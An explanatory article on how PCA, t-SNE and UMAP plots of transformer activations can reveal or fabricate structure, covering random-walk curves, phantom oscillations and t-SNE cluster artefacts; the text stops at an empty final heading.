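# Low-dimensional structure in transformer activations and how PCA, t-SNE and other projections show or hide it

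## Activations and the projections used to picture them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and updates that list many times before producing an output. To see how a model organises its input, researchers often plot these lists as points in two or three dimensions and look for clusters, lines or loops. The practice is older than transformers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

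A two-dimensional plot of points with a thousand coordinates loses information. The structure that remains depends on both the model and the projection method, so a reader needs to know how the activation vectors arise and what each method does to them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) follows the standard account, in which each position starts with the sum of its token's embedding and a position embedding, a vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence.

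These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every position, a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

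$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Here, an activation is the vector the network computes for one position at one layer, so a ten-token sentence in a twelve-layer model gives 120 activations. Each typically has between 768 and 12,288 coordinates, according to *Week 4*, a Northeastern University course page on the geometry of representations.

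The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Plotting coordinate 12 against coordinate 407 would therefore be arbitrary, and the directions for a useful plot have to be found some other way. The same researchers found that most of the variation in large models' token embeddings lies in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which gives some reason to expect that a few directions will capture much of the variation in activations too.

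A word's activation differs from sentence to sentence because attention mixes in the context. Researchers often average out this variation by taking a class mean, the average activation over all occurrences of one word or category. If the context adds unrelated variation with variance $s^2$ to each occurrence, averaging $n$ independent occurrences reduces that variance to $s^2/n$. The Northeastern page subtracts the mean for examples without a property from the mean for examples with it, which gives a direction for the property.

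A plot of class means hides how widely the individual occurrences scatter, so two categories that overlap heavily can look separate. Averaging also makes low-dimensional pictures easier to get, since $K$ class means never span more than $K-1$ dimensions. Any three class means lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot of them will capture 100% of their variance whatever the model has learned.

### Why the input should have a known structure

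Suppose that activations for a set of news articles form a ring on a plot. The ring might come from the articles, from something the model does to them, or from the plotting method, and there is no known answer to check against. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to use two-dimensional plots to generate hypotheses and to test each hypothesis by other means. They also warn that a visual impression can mislead and is hard to discard afterwards.

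A researcher can check a plot of activations by using synthetic inputs generated by a known rule. The rule determines which inputs are close together and which are far apart, so the researcher can compare distances on the plot with distances under the rule. The researcher can also leave out the model and apply the plotting method directly to the generating points, to see how the method alone affects that kind of shape. A match between the plot and the rule is evidence that the activations contain the structure. Testing whether the model's output depends on that structure requires changing the activations and observing the output.

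### Principal component analysis

A projection is any rule that maps high-dimensional vectors to a few dimensions. It is linear if it subtracts the mean and multiplies by one fixed matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear projection onto the directions along which the data vary most. The method dates from 1901, but the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960. It shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

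Take $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ coordinates.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Form the covariance matrix, a $d \times d$ table: $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $v_k$ for which $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$. They can always be chosen at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
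4. Project. The position of activation $i$ on component $k$ is $z_{ik} = v_k \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$. A two-dimensional plot uses $k = 1$ and $k = 2$.
5. Compute the variance explained, the share of the total variance that lies along the $m$ components shown: $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)/(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$.

In practice software usually skips the covariance matrix and applies a singular value decomposition to the centred data, which gives the same directions.

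PCA retains at least as much variance as any other linear map to the same number of dimensions. The squared distances between all ordered pairs of the $n$ points on a PCA plot add up to $2n^2$ times the variance shown, so maximising the variance also maximises this sum. Squaring gives long distances most of the weight, so PCA keeps the broad layout of the data along a few directions but can lose a small, regular pattern entirely.

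Projecting onto perpendicular directions also never lengthens a distance. Two activations that are far apart on a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but two that coincide on the plot may differ greatly along a direction it omits. The review by de Bodt and colleagues includes a PCA of 3,450 human genotypes in which one group overlaps with others on the first two components but separates from them on the third.

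The first two components explain very different shares of the variance in different datasets. They explained 49.1% in the reviewers' data on mouse brain cells, after some preprocessing, 5.8% in the genotypes, and 6.6% in 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. A plot of two components can still be accurate about what it shows, but in the last two cases it leaves out more than nine tenths of the variation.

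A high share of explained variance also does not establish that the plot shows the right thing. Barez and colleagues argue that variance alone cannot capture much of the information of interest, because that information depends on the context or the region of activation space. They add that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, while a model's underlying features may overlap. In recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering (adding a vector to an activation to change the model's output).

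### A circle that PCA hides

A small example makes the gap between variance and visibility exact. Place points evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that a point at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Each of these has mean 0 and variance 0.5. Now give every point a third coordinate $w$ that has nothing to do with $\theta$, with mean 0 and variance 4. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is diagonal:

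$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the total variance is 5. The first component is the $w$ direction, with 80% of the variance. The second and third components lie in the plane of the circle. Because their eigenvalues are equal, all directions in that plane have the same variance, and rounding error or random variation in the sample determines which one PCA returns first. We will assume that the second component is $\cos\theta$.

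| Components plotted | Variance explained | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.5/5 = 90% | A horizontal band of height 2, with the circle edge-on |
| 2 and 3 | 1/5 = 20% | The whole circle |

The standard plot of the top two components explains 90% of the variance but doesn't show the circle. Points at 90 and 270 degrees are a full diameter apart on the circle, yet they fall on the same spot in the plot if they have the same $w$. Reducing the variance of $w$ from 4 to 0.4 would bring the circle into the first two components. The plot would then be more informative, even though it would explain only 1/1.4, or 71%, of the variance.

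In this example, plotting the second component against the third is enough to show the circle. With real activations, a researcher may have dozens of pairs of components to check, and the circle's two directions may not fall on neighbouring components. PCA can also mislead in the opposite way, by producing smooth, regular curves from random data.

### Effective rank

Variance explained depends on how many components one decides to show. Effective rank summarises all the eigenvalues in one number. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

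$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The result is exactly $r$ if the variance is spread equally over $r$ directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of the variance lies along one direction. It effectively counts the directions that carry much of the variance, though it need not be a whole number.

The circle alone has variance shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and an effective rank of 2. Adding the third coordinate changes the shares to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and lowers the effective rank to about 1.9, even though the points now occupy three dimensions. The effective rank falls because it measures only how evenly the variance is spread, and the strong new direction makes the spread less even.

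### t-SNE

PCA chooses directions and plots each point by its position along them. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) moves the points around in the plane until near neighbours in the original space are near neighbours there too. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* because a linear map usually cannot keep very similar points close together when the data lie on a curved surface.

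The procedure begins by turning distances into affinities. For each activation $x_i$, place a Gaussian bell curve on it and ask how much of the curve's weight falls on each other activation $x_j$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and for each point $i$ the program searches for the width $\sigma_i$ at which $2^{H_i}$ equals that number, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the affinities around the point. Like effective rank, perplexity converts an entropy into a count, in this case roughly the number of neighbours that matter for each point. The width is small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and most current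 programs use 30 by default.

The program then makes the affinities symmetric, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, which also ensures that an isolated point still has some influence on the result. In the plane, where activation $i$ has the position $y_i$, it computes a matching set of affinities from a curve with much heavier tails, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

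The heavy tails of the Student-t curve address what t-SNE's two inventors call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance apart, while in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but its area by only 4 in the plane, so a flat map has far too little room for all the points at a moderate distance. The Student-t curve lets these points move outwards. Its unnormalised affinity falls to 0.01 at a distance of almost 10, compared with about 2.1 for a Gaussian $\exp(-d^2)$.

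What remains is to make the two sets of affinities agree. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

and it treats the two possible mistakes very differently. Take a pair of close neighbours with $p = 0.01$ that the map places too far apart, at $q = 0.001$. The pair adds 0.023 to the sum. Swap the numbers, so that the map puts two distant points too close together, and the pair contributes −0.0023. That mistake costs something only because the affinities must add up to 1, which leaves less for other pairs. Separating true neighbours is therefore expensive, and setting strangers side by side is cheap.

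To reduce the divergence, the program starts from some layout of the points and repeatedly moves each one a small step against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}.$$

Each term in the step moves $y_i$ towards $y_j$ when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, and away from it when $p_{ij}$ is smaller. In the original experiments, the points started in a tiny random cloud and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, the program multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4. This is called early exaggeration, and it helps clusters form while they can still move past one another. The divergence has many local minima, so different starting layouts can produce different maps. Many current programs start from a PCA plot instead of a random cloud, which gives the large-scale arrangement some connection to the data.

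### UMAP

In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced a faster alternative to t-SNE that uses the same two kinds of force. UMAP links every point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), gives each link a weight that is 1 for the nearest neighbour and decays with distance after that, and lays out the resulting graph in the plane. Links pull their two ends together. Pushing every point away from every other would be slow, so each time the program applies a pull, it also pushes the point away from a few others picked at random, normally five. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points may pack, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) rewrote both methods in one notation and found that the random sampling greatly weakens the repulsion. On images of handwritten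 digits, UMAP's map resembled a t-SNE map with the attraction multiplied by about four. Stronger attraction gives tighter clusters with more white space between them and tends to represent continuous structures better, while stronger repulsion separates discrete groups better and preserves more of each point's nearest neighbours.

### What can be read off a neighbour map

Some features of a t-SNE plot do not correspond to anything in the data. The divergence that t-SNE minimizes depends on the map only through the distances between its points. Rotating or mirroring the map leaves the divergence unchanged, so the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning.

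The gaps between clusters are hardly more informative. At a distance of ten Gaussian widths, the affinity is around $10^{-22}$ of its peak. At twenty widths it is smaller still, but both values are effectively zero, so the two distances have almost the same effect on the plot. Many implementations set the affinity to zero for all but each point's nearest neighbours, keeping three times as many neighbours as the perplexity. Cluster sizes are unreliable for a related reason. Doubling every distance inside an isolated cluster also doubles the Gaussian widths needed to match the perplexity, so the affinities stay the same.

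Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated 5,000 points in ten dimensions, forming ten well-separated clusters whose centres were all equally far apart. In the PCA projection, the clusters overlapped. t-SNE separated them but arranged some in a ring around the others, so a reader would naturally conclude that certain clusters were more closely related. With less clearly structured data, a neighbour map can also show clusters where there are none. McInnes and colleagues warn of the same danger in UMAP, especially with small and noisy samples, and compare it to seeing constellations among the stars.

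t-SNE does preserve each point's neighbourhood. Nearer neighbours have larger affinities, so the divergence favours maps that keep the same near neighbours in the same order. The exact order seems to matter less, since the map of the digits barely changed when Böhm and colleagues replaced the Gaussian affinities with equal ones for each point's 15 nearest neighbours. When de Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and a closely related distance-preserving method scored higher on the correlation between distances in the map and distances in the original space.

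Knowing which points are neighbours can be enough to recover the shape of the data. The original t-SNE paper tested the method on photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 evenly spaced angles, so the views of each object should form a closed loop. t-SNE drew this loop for many of the objects. When an object looked much the same from the front and the back, t-SNE distorted the loop by placing the opposite views close together, which reflected their similar pixels but misrepresented the rotation.

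Researchers often run PCA on activations first and pass only the leading components to t-SNE (30 in the original experiments). This step can discard a pattern that lies along a low-variance direction. Each PCA component is a direction in activation space, so researchers can project new activations onto it or shift existing ones along it. Standard t-SNE returns only a position for each point it was run on, with no corresponding direction in the model. Neither method uses labels, which researchers add only as colours on the finished map, but a projection fitted to the labels needs its own checks.

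## A random walk seen through PCA

A random walk is a path that moves in a new random direction at every step. Its position after step $t$ is $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, where the steps $\xi_t$ are independent and average out to zero. Each position is close to the one before it, and the path has no other structure, yet its PCA plot can look like a smooth curve when the walk has many dimensions. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* shows this by increasing the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, the plot of the first two components is a scribble. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, the plot starts to look smoother, and in 500 dimensions the path runs steadily from left to right, going down and then up.

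This matters for transformers because the residual stream is a running sum, so the activations at one position also form a path from layer to layer. If the layers' outputs pointed in unrelated directions, the path would be a random walk of a few dozen steps in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The post describes similar plots for the layers of neural networks, interpreted as showing that one behaviour develops with depth while another peaks and then returns to its starting level, but PCA of a random walk produces both patterns too.

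### Where the curve comes from

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the shape of the curve in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Suppose the walk has $n$ steps in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ much larger than $n$, and scale the steps so that their squared length averages 1. The $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the centred positions is easier to work with than the $d \times d$ covariance matrix. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor, and its eigenvectors show how the path's position along each component changes over time.

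1. In a high-dimensional space, independent random steps are almost perpendicular, so $\xi_s \cdot \xi_t \approx 0$ for two different steps and $\xi_t \cdot \xi_t \approx 1$.
2. Each position is the sum of the steps so far. Before centring, the inner product of positions $s$ and $t$ is therefore about $\min(s,t)$, the number of steps they share. This matrix no longer contains anything random, which is why different high-dimensional walks give nearly the same plot.
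3. Away from the ends of the walk, the inverse of this matrix turns a sequence $u_t$ into $2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$. For a cosine, the result is the same cosine multiplied by a constant:

$$2\cos\omega t - \cos\omega(t-1) - \cos\omega(t+1) = 2(1-\cos\omega)\cos\omega t.$$

4. After centring, the cosines that also fit at the two ends are those with a whole number $k$ of half-waves over the walk, so $\omega = \pi k/n$. Inverting the constant gives the eigenvalues:

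$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,(1-\cos(\pi k/n))} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The eigenvalues add up to about $n^2/6$, so component $k$ explains a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance.

| Component | Share of variance | Half-waves over the walk | Shape when plotted against component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 | |
| 2 | 15% | 2 | Parabola |
| 3 | 7% | 3 | S-shaped cubic |
| 4 | 4% | 4 | W or M |

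A random walk of 1,000 steps moves in 1,000 nearly perpendicular directions, yet two principal components explain 76% of its variance and twelve explain 95%. Its effective rank is about 5. A researcher who saw these figures for a set of activations might well conclude that the model had compressed its input into a few dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the theory by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first five components followed the predicted cosines so closely that the differences were generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. The variances also matched, except among the last components, which carry almost no variance. The steps don't need to be equally large in all directions, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. When they used steps with a random covariance matrix in only 1,000 dimensions, the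 curves were noisier but still recognisable.

### Lissajous curves

The position along component $k$ after $t$ steps is

$$z_k(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

so the frequency rises with $k$ and the height of the wave falls as $1/k$. Plotting two such waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, a figure familiar from oscilloscopes. Components 1 and 2 give a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Components 2 and 3 give a curve that crosses itself once, a little like a child's drawing of a fish.

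The bend in the parabola corresponds to a right angle in the full space. Because the steps are almost perpendicular, the squared distance between two positions equals the number of steps between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. The squared distance is $n/2$ from the start to the middle, $n/2$ from the middle to the end, and $n$ from the start to the end, so the three points form a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the middle. They also form a right angle on the plot of components 1 and 2 if both axes have the same scale.

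The parabola turns at the midpoint of whatever stretch of the walk we analyze. Any stretch of a random walk is itself a random walk, so if we run PCA on the first half alone, we get a complete parabola that turns a quarter of the way through the original walk. The turn at the midpoint of the full walk therefore isn't evidence that something happened there.

The first component dominates even when a random walk has few dimensions. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, it tends to explain at least 61% of the walk's variance, regardless of the number of dimensions or steps.

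### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Ecologists have long known a similar curve as the horseshoe or arch effect. If they record which plants grow at sites along a hillside, from the wet bottom to the dry top, a plot of the sites based on their species often bends into an arch, even if the sites differ only in moisture. Neighbouring sites share many species, but once two sites have none in common, greater separation on the hillside can't make their species lists any more different. The species-based distances between far-apart sites are therefore too short for the points to lie on a straight line. The same is true of a random walk, where distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

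Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. Shinn (2023) calls the waves that PCA finds in data without any oscillation "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) trace these waves to signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. They cite a 1992 case in which PCA of natural images produced wave-like components because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components, and they conclude that any such result is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

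Small shifts are enough for PCA to produce waves from a single random pattern. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a vector from 50 random values, each repeated five times, and made 1,000 copies with random shifts, wrapping the end around to the beginning. PCA of the copies gave sines and cosines. The covariance between two entries then depends only on their distance around the loop. A matrix with this property is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves, whatever the original vector. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's proof uses the same fact, since the matrix for a long random walk approaches a circulant one.

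Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested how much continuity the Lissajous curves require by adding a pull towards the origin, $x_t = (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, so that the influence of earlier positions gradually fades. They again took 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the pull needs about 5,000 steps to take effect, and the plots looked almost identical to those of a free walk. With $\alpha = 0.001$, it needs about 500 steps, and the plots began to differ visibly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs about five steps, and the Lissajous curves were unrecognisable.

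### Training runs as paths

Researchers also use PCA to follow a model through training, with each point representing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) rather than an activation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this with the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, after randomly projecting them to 30,000 dimensions. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the path closely resembled a random walk. The first component had more variance than the theory predicts, and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. The network was still learning during these steps and ended with 71% accuracy on images it had not trained on, so a random-walk curve is also poor evidence that a network isn't learning.

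Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* when they wanted to interpret a turning point in one of their plots. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 pairs $(x, y)$. Within each sequence, $y$ was a fixed linear function of $x$ plus noise, and the model had to predict each $y$ by working out the function from the earlier pairs. The functions came from a list whose length varied from model to model. A model could memorise the list or learn ridge regression, a method that also works for functions outside the list.

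Carroll and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its predictions on 512 fixed sequences and ran one PCA on all the models' checkpoints together. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. Models with short lists of functions went straight towards the memorising solution, while models with 362 functions or more went towards ridge regression and stayed there. The paths of models between these two groups bent towards ridge regression and then turned away.

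The researchers warn that a random walk could produce such a turn. They still accept the turn because the models' error on new functions changed direction at the same time. For lists of 16 to 128 functions, this error fell and then rose, with its minimum at the turning point of the second component. The error doesn't come from the PCA, so the agreement is good evidence for the turn. The overall shape of the curves is less certain, because evenly spaced checkpoints gave rather different curves from the mixture of spacings in the main analysis.

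A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues that some turning points are worth taking seriously. If a process develops in stages, the first component may track its progress, and the turning point in the second may mark the midpoint of the process, even when it falls far from the middle of the recording. The commenter has only a partial proof and advises caution.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, studied training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They represented each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it assigned to about 10,000 texts, so each point in their plots represents a whole model. The paths of five model sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, nearly overlapped on the leading PCA components, but t-SNE showed them as separate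 strands.

All the models change in similar ways as they learn to predict text, and PCA shows this shared change because it accounts for most of the variance. t-SNE separates the runs because it preserves neighbourhoods, and a checkpoint's nearest neighbours usually come from its own run. Late in training, consecutive checkpoints differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte of text, whereas the final models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7.

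t-SNE produced an artefact of its own. In a three-dimensional map, the later part of one run seemed to follow a spiral. Kishino and colleagues repeated the analysis with perplexities from 20 to 50 and found that the spiral's period grew with the perplexity. They concluded that it came mainly from the visualisation.

### A helix that may be more than smoothness

An ordered set of inputs can produce the same curves as a path through time. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks used simplified attention that gave every token equal weight, so they were not full transformers. The learned embeddings of the proton and neutron numbers formed a helix when projected onto the first three principal components. Binding energy changes fairly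 smoothly as nuclei grow, so phantom oscillations are an obvious possible explanation for the helix.

Kitouni and colleagues argue against this in two ways. First, they kept a few leading components, set the rest to zero and ran the remainder of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy. This is evidence that it relies on those components, but it doesn't rule out a curve caused by smoothness, because the leading components of a random walk also preserve most of the information about each point's position along it.

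Their second argument is stronger. The proton embeddings split into even and odd numbers, as physics would suggest, because pairing makes nuclei with even numbers of protons more tightly bound. Smoothness pushes such rapid alternation into the last components. In a random walk with 118 steps, one for each proton number, the fastest alternating pattern would have less than a five-thousandth of the first component's variance, so it would not appear on a plot of the first two components.

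The researchers also fitted a helix to the embeddings and found that changing its shape changed the network's predictions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions.

### Checking a curve against a random walk

A researcher can build random walks that match the data and see whether they give the same plot. One way is to take the differences between successive activations, flip the sign of each at random, and add them up again. These surrogate data keep the number and lengths of the steps, including any growth from layer to layer, but lose any steady direction of travel. Repeating this several hundred times gives a range of turning points and variance shares to compare with the real ones. The surrogates also need to be continuous, like the data. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests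 permuting the data to break their correlations, but this also destroys their continuity, so even an ordinary random walk would look significant by comparison.

Another quick check is to plot each component against the step number. In a random walk, component $k$ crosses zero $k$ times, and the first component has four times the variance of the second and nine times that of the third. A leading component that oscillates faster than this, like the even-odd split, needs another explanation. A match with the random-walk pattern is less conclusive, as the ResNet run showed.

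It also helps to measure distances in the full space, where no projection can distort them. In a random walk, squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kishino and colleagues estimated the growth exponent late in Pythia's training. For the weights it was between 0.8 and 1.1, close to the random-walk value of 1, so a smooth curve in a PCA of them would be unsurprising. For the models' output probabilities it was only 0.15 to 0.33.

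The strongest check is to predict something outside the original plot, such as the error on new functions in the regression experiment. Suppose a plot of layers 1 to 12 turns at layer 6, and a researcher suspects that the model starts doing something different there. If that is right, the turn should stay near layer 6 when the researcher reruns PCA on layers 5 to 12. In a random walk, it would move to around layer 8 or 9. If the turn stays, the researcher can test whether the model depends on layer 6's contribution by removing it and measuring how much the model's output changes.

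## Nearly equidistant points seen through t-SNE

Independent random points in many dimensions are almost equidistant, for much the same reason that the steps of a high-dimensional random walk are almost perpendicular. If each of $d$ coordinates is independent noise with variance 1, the squared distance between two points averages $2d$, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2d}$. That is 20 ± 9 in 10 dimensions and 2,000 ± 89 in 1,000 dimensions, where the distances hardly differ relative to their size.

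Activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the distances between them can be nearly equal. t-SNE magnifies the small differences that remain. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a reader therefore cannot infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered. It also proves that a t-SNE plot cannot show how extreme an outlier is.

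### A constant that cancels

t-SNE uses the original data only through its affinities, which depend on squared distances. Write $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to all of them:

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

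The factor containing $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This happens at every width $\sigma_i$, so the perplexity search finds the same widths as before. From the same starting layout, t-SNE then produces the same map.

Take a point with two neighbours and a width of 1:

| Squared distances | Distances | Ratio of distances | Affinities |
|---|---|---|---|
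| 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| 101 and 104 | 10.05 and 10.20 | 1.015 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

Before the shift, one neighbour was twice as far away as the other. Afterwards it is only 1.5% further away, but t-SNE treats the two cases identically. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also makes no difference.

For any dataset, there is always a shifted one in which every squared distance between two points is larger by exactly $C$. It can be built by adding one new coordinate for each point, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that point and 0 for all the others. This construction needs about as many dimensions as there are points. With more points than dimensions, an exact shift is usually impossible, but noise can produce an approximate one.

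### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart and close to 0 for clusters that are barely separated.

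Adding a constant to the squared distances brings the ratio of $a$ to $b$ closer to 1, so the silhouette score falls. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset with the original score multiplied by that factor. t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of maps from the impostor as from the original at every perplexity.

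The recipe for an impostor is short:

1. Compute all squared distances and divide them by the largest.
2. Multiply them by a small number, such as 0.01.
3. Add 1 to the squared distance between every pair of different points. All of them now lie between 1 and 1.01.
4. Find coordinates that produce these distances, using classical multidimensional scaling.

Bergam and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real data and the impostor were almost indistinguishable. A table of the distances between all pairs of points showed clear blocks for the real clusters but much fainter ones for the impostor.

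The impostor preserves the order of the distances, so each cell keeps its nearest neighbours. Its clusters are real, though weak by the silhouette score.

PCA reveals the impostor in a different way, through the share of variance that the first two components explain. The shift adds the same amount to the variance along every component, so the components stay in the same order and a plot of the first two looks much the same. But their share of the variance falls sharply, approaching 2/2,637, or 0.08%, as the multiplier in step 2 shrinks. A PCA plot normally states this share on its axes, while a t-SNE plot has no equivalent figure.

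### Equidistant points, and points that differ by 1%

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, showed that when all the distances between points are exactly equal, the best possible t-SNE map puts every point in the same place. Equal distances give equal affinities, and a map matches them perfectly only if all its own distances are equal. In a plane, more than three points can be equally far apart only if they coincide. The best map also puts every point in the same place when the perplexity is at least $n-1$, one less than the number of points, because each point's affinities to all the others are then equal.

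When 200 points are exactly equidistant, each has 199 equally important neighbours at any kernel width, so t-SNE cannot reach a perplexity of 30. Once the distances differ slightly, it can reach 30 by shrinking the widths until those differences matter. Bergam and colleagues constructed several sets of 200 almost equidistant points, with corresponding squared distances that differed by at most 1% from one set to another, and t-SNE drew strikingly different pictures of them.

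This follows from the impostor construction. Any two datasets of the same size, however different their maps, can be turned into impostors that keep their own maps while the distances within each set approach 1. Every map that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from an almost equidistant dataset. Bergam and colleagues also ran UMAP on their 200-point sets and found the same instability, although UMAP lacks the exact invariance.

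Random perturbations are less likely than these deliberate ones to produce a convincing picture, but they still affect the map. Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 random points from a sphere in 20 dimensions and found many points plotted beside others that were not close to them in the data. In 100,000 dimensions, where the points are far closer to equidistant, the whole map shrank. Readers would probably miss the shrinkage, because plotting software usually enlarges a map to fill the frame and de Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving the tick marks off t-SNE axes.

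### When clusters are sure to appear

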